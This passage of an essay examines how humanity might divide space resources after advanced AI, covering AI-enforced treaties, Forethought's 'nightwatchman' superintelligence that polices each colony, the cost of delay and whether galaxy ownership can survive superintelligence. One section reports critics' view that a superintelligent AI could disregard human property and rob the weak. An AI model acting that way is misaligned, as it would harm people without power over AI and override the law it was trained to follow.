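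Forethought also describes ways AI could make promises more binding. Each government could put AI systems in charge of retaliation, or give them the power to damage its own side if it broke the deal. The other government would then have to verify that these systems worked that way, which raises the same inspection problem. The two governments could instead build a joint military force run by AI and bound to enforce the terms. A human world police force strong enough to do this would strongly tempt anyone able to seize it. An AI force might in principle be tamper-proof, though nobody has built one.

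Less ambitious deals could cover only certain resources or last only twenty years. These are easier to sign, but both sides would spend the last few years racing for a stronger position in the next negotiation, much as halibut crews spent each closure preparing for the next opening. The essay is "more hopeful than not" that some mixture of these methods would work, but raises the concern that leaders may find the most promising ones too strange to trust.

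That worry seems well founded. All of the stronger methods depend on reliable inspection of AI systems, which would have to be in place before either side is far ahead. Engineers would therefore have to finish the hardest part of the work when their governments trusted each other least.

### An enforcer on every probe

Enforcement gets harder with distance. The governments that promised in Berlin to protect the people of the Congo took more than twenty years to act. If one group conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and each might prefer to let someone else deal with it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) therefore proposes sending an enforcer with every probe, an idea taken from a passing remark in AI 2040's plan for governing space. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used "night-watchman state" for a government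 that only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

Each probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, with a short list of rules. It would remain stronger than anyone in the colony the probe founded, and it would have to monitor large industrial projects and any new AI systems. Any further probe leaving the colony would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman and comply with rules against wasteful racing. The colonists could otherwise govern themselves as they liked. They could also ask the nightwatchman to enforce contracts with people in other star systems. Without that enforcement, such contracts would be hard to trust, because someone on Earth who traded favours with a partner in Andromeda might keep their side for two million years before learning that the partner had cheated from the start.

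The rules would cover harms that one colony could do to all the others, even if every star could defend itself. These include a race that burns up resources for speed and a physical disaster such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy everything in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. The rules would also forbid creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Small risks add up across many colonies. If each of a billion colonies had a one in 100 million chance of causing such a disaster, the chance of avoiding one altogether would be about one in 22,000.

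The proposed nightwatchman would address two problems. Colonial officers like Lugard could commit their governments to wars and treaties because nobody there could stop them. In Hanson's model, colonists burn resources to travel faster because nobody can enforce property rights ahead of the colonisation front. A nightwatchman could recognise an absent owner's claim to a star, which would make arriving first much less valuable.

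Forethought raises serious objections to its own plan for nightwatchmen that enforce a narrow code. The plan would lock in a set of rules, perhaps forever. If the rules were too broad, they could prevent moral progress, and if they were too narrow, people would find ways around them. Identical nightwatchmen could all share one fatal bug. Using different designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one has a flaw. The plan would also require extensive surveillance, and some people would find life under it worse even if the nightwatchmen rarely interfered. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once expansion had carried the galaxies too far apart to affect each other, but that would do nothing about suffering within a galaxy. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code.

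Everyone would also have to accept the rules before the first probe left. A faster probe could overtake an earlier one bound for a distant galaxy, but someone who launched for a nearby star without a nightwatchman could settle there before anyone caught up.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes starting on Earth, with an AI that would keep the peace between countries and stop premature claims to space. It describes an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gave the other major powers parts of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside Earth. Nobody today would feel bound by that treaty, because the powers of 1700 had no right to speak for later generations and did not understand what they were trading. On this argument, the same would be true of a government that bought a large part of the universe now.

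A reply to that proposal raises the question of what happens if negotiations fail. Countries bargain today knowing that war is the last resort. If an AI prevented war, each country could keep what it had on Earth. But nobody has anything in space to keep, so the AI's designers would have to choose a default division, or a ban that lasts until everyone agrees. Either choice favours somebody and so affects how space is divided, which is the question the proposal is supposed to postpone. A major power that expected to do better without the AI might refuse to let anyone build it.

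### What a year's delay costs

The accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Light leaving Earth today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and each year of delay shrinks that distance by about one light year. The reachable volume depends on the cube of the distance, so the yearly loss is about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion, which is close to Toby Ord's estimate of one part in five billion. If humanity reflected for 10,000 years before expanding, it would lose roughly one part in 500,000 of what it could reach. Even a million years of reflection would lose only one part in 5,000.

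The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the loss sound much larger in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that every second of delay in settling our local group of galaxy clusters loses the chance of at least 100 trillion human lives. But he concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because the resources will last for billions of years. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

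A claimant who waits alone loses far more than one who waits along with its rivals. Suppose two rivals have equal industries in space that double every year. If only one waits a year, it ends up with a third of the sunlight instead of half, a loss of a sixth of the total. If both wait, each still gets half, and humanity loses about a five-billionth of the total. The claimant who waits alone therefore loses several hundred million times as much as humanity would if both waited, so a government could accept the argument for patience and still refuse to be the first to wait.

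Agreements to pause also break down. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the main US-Russian nuclear arms treaties, the last of which expired in 2026, lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A government that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might need a little over ten years to build a dangerous AI with them. Plan A therefore aims to finish within ten or twenty years. Physics would allow a pause thousands of times longer, so the limit comes almost entirely from people's ability to keep an agreement.

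### Whether anyone could own a galaxy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who founded the investment firm Situational Awareness, has said he is already saving money to buy galaxies (Landymore, 2026, *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*). The matter within reach amounts to about 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way. If they sold for as much as all the world's assets, roughly $500 trillion, each would cost $25,000.

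Critics of such plans think property rights will not survive superintelligence. Owners keep their property because they, or a state, can defend it. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had better weapons. An AI far more powerful than any state would have no need to respect a land register. Several such AIs might respect each other's property, but that would give them no reason to respect a human's. Even an AI that cared about people might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it arrived.

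Defenders reply that AI companies try to train their systems to follow published rules, which include obeying the law. If that training succeeds, the later economy could grow out of the present one without anyone abolishing property. Some also argue that rules about who owns what spare everyone the losses of fighting, and that a powerful AI that robbed the weak might lose the trust of its equals. If there is even a modest chance that property will survive, it makes sense to think about how to divide it.

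The history in earlier sections partly supports both sides. Settlers' titles in Oklahoma held up very well against other settlers, and European governments mostly respected each other's borders in Africa, but neither group showed the same respect for the Kiowa or the Congolese. Property rules have lasted best among people who could make trouble for each other. That is some comfort to people who will still have power over AI systems, but very little to anyone else. Even shareholders may not have that power, since a company's executives or its government could control its AI more directly than they do.

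AI 2040 assumes that property survives. Its epilogue gives people claims to space resources and lets them sell, so the rich could buy other people's galaxies. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the forecasters moved this material out of the main scenario because they feared that galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington. That fear may be overstated, since people laughed at the first serious proposal to auction the airwaves, and governments later adopted the idea.

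A stronger criticism is that this plan would create a permanent underclass, even if its members were rich by today's standards. If people can eventually live for as long as their energy supply lasts, someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. Expecting such a division would also encourage people to grab as much as they can beforehand and to oppose any safety measure that might delay their gains. Fishing crews had the same incentive when they expected officials to base quotas on past catches.

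Russia tried something similar in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for shares of national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums. A few insiders became extremely rich. One remedy would be to make shares of space impossible to sell. Another would be to hand out resources in stages, for instance 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a thousand years, so later generations could correct early mistakes. Forethought suggests capping how much of a future share anyone can trade away, perhaps at 10%, and letting an agreed AI cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them.

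Each remedy has a drawback. A ban on sales blocks trades that would help both sides, such as one between someone who wants a comfortable life on Earth and someone who would put a galaxy to good use. If shares are handed out by headcount in stages, people who can copy themselves before the next stage can get more, unless the rules count all the copies as one person. Still, limits on ownership can succeed, as in Alaska, which caps how much halibut quota one person may own and has a fishery that works well. Handing out shares in stages has another advantage, which is that it partly freezes the allocation. People get something now, so they have less reason to race, and most of the resource is left to be allocated later.

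### Who a division would leave out

The most important difference between space and Oklahoma or Africa is that, as far as anyone knows, nobody lives in the places people would be claiming. In Oklahoma and Africa, taking land from its inhabitants did more harm than all the effort wasted in racing for it. A rush for the asteroids could waste the entire rent without displacing anyone.

People on Earth could still lose a lot. International law has long described space as "the province of all mankind", which Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) contrasts with SpaceX's dominance of Earth orbit. In Plan A, the United States and China make the deal, and other countries join later with access to the AI and a share of the wealth but hardly any vote. *Introducing Plan A* says the plan doesn't strictly need to include them and calls doing so "a nice gesture". African rulers were in a similar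 position in 1885, when the powers in Berlin could promise to look after them but didn't need their consent.

Countries outside a deal might have more leverage than those rulers did. They could refuse to recognise claims, deny launch sites or tracking stations, or withhold materials that the leaders need. But this leverage weakens as industry in space becomes self-sufficient, so these countries would have to bargain early as well.

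Future generations cannot bargain. The night-watchman proposal for Earth suggests leaving the names of the United States and China out of the AI's rules, because a permanent text that named them could preserve their power long after few people lived there. It compares this to an old treaty that still gave the Vatican great influence. AI systems might also have interests, if some turn out to be conscious, and the people dividing up resources would be deciding for them too. Nineteenth-century governments were often sure that the people they left out had no claim worth considering, so confidence that AI systems have no such claim should count for little.

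### Reasoning from a few chosen cases

People can find a historical case to support almost any view of a future race. Someone who thinks a few governments can agree to wait will cite Antarctica, and someone who doubts it will cite Africa. The two cases differ in climate, population, expected value, ease of inspection and what the governments wanted, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

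The four freezes compared earlier have all held so far. Even if they were a random sample of possible freezes, four successes out of four would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 53%, at 95% confidence. They are not a random sample, because historians remember signed treaties better than failed talks. They are also not independent, because the United States and the Soviet Union were leading parties to both the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty.

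Comparisons within a single case are better evidence about causes, because most other things stayed the same. Examples include Alaska's halibut season before and after catch shares, and British policy in Cameroon before and after the French threat. But the same causes might not operate among governments advised by superintelligent AI. Such governments might understand each other's intentions much better, or make promises they could not break. They might also have only weeks to react.

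The AI Futures Project compares its planning to working out how best to fight a third world war, and calls the AI transition "an even larger departure from past case-studies". Military planners still study past wars, but they have often prepared to fight the previous war again.

Historical comparisons can also influence the events they are supposed to predict. Rosebery borrowed the phrase "pegging out claims" from mining, and it made a doubtful purchase in East Africa sound like ordinary prudence. A government may hold off on making claims as long as it trusts its rivals to do the same. If its officials learn to think of space as the next Scramble for Africa, they may lose that trust and start claiming before any rival has moved.
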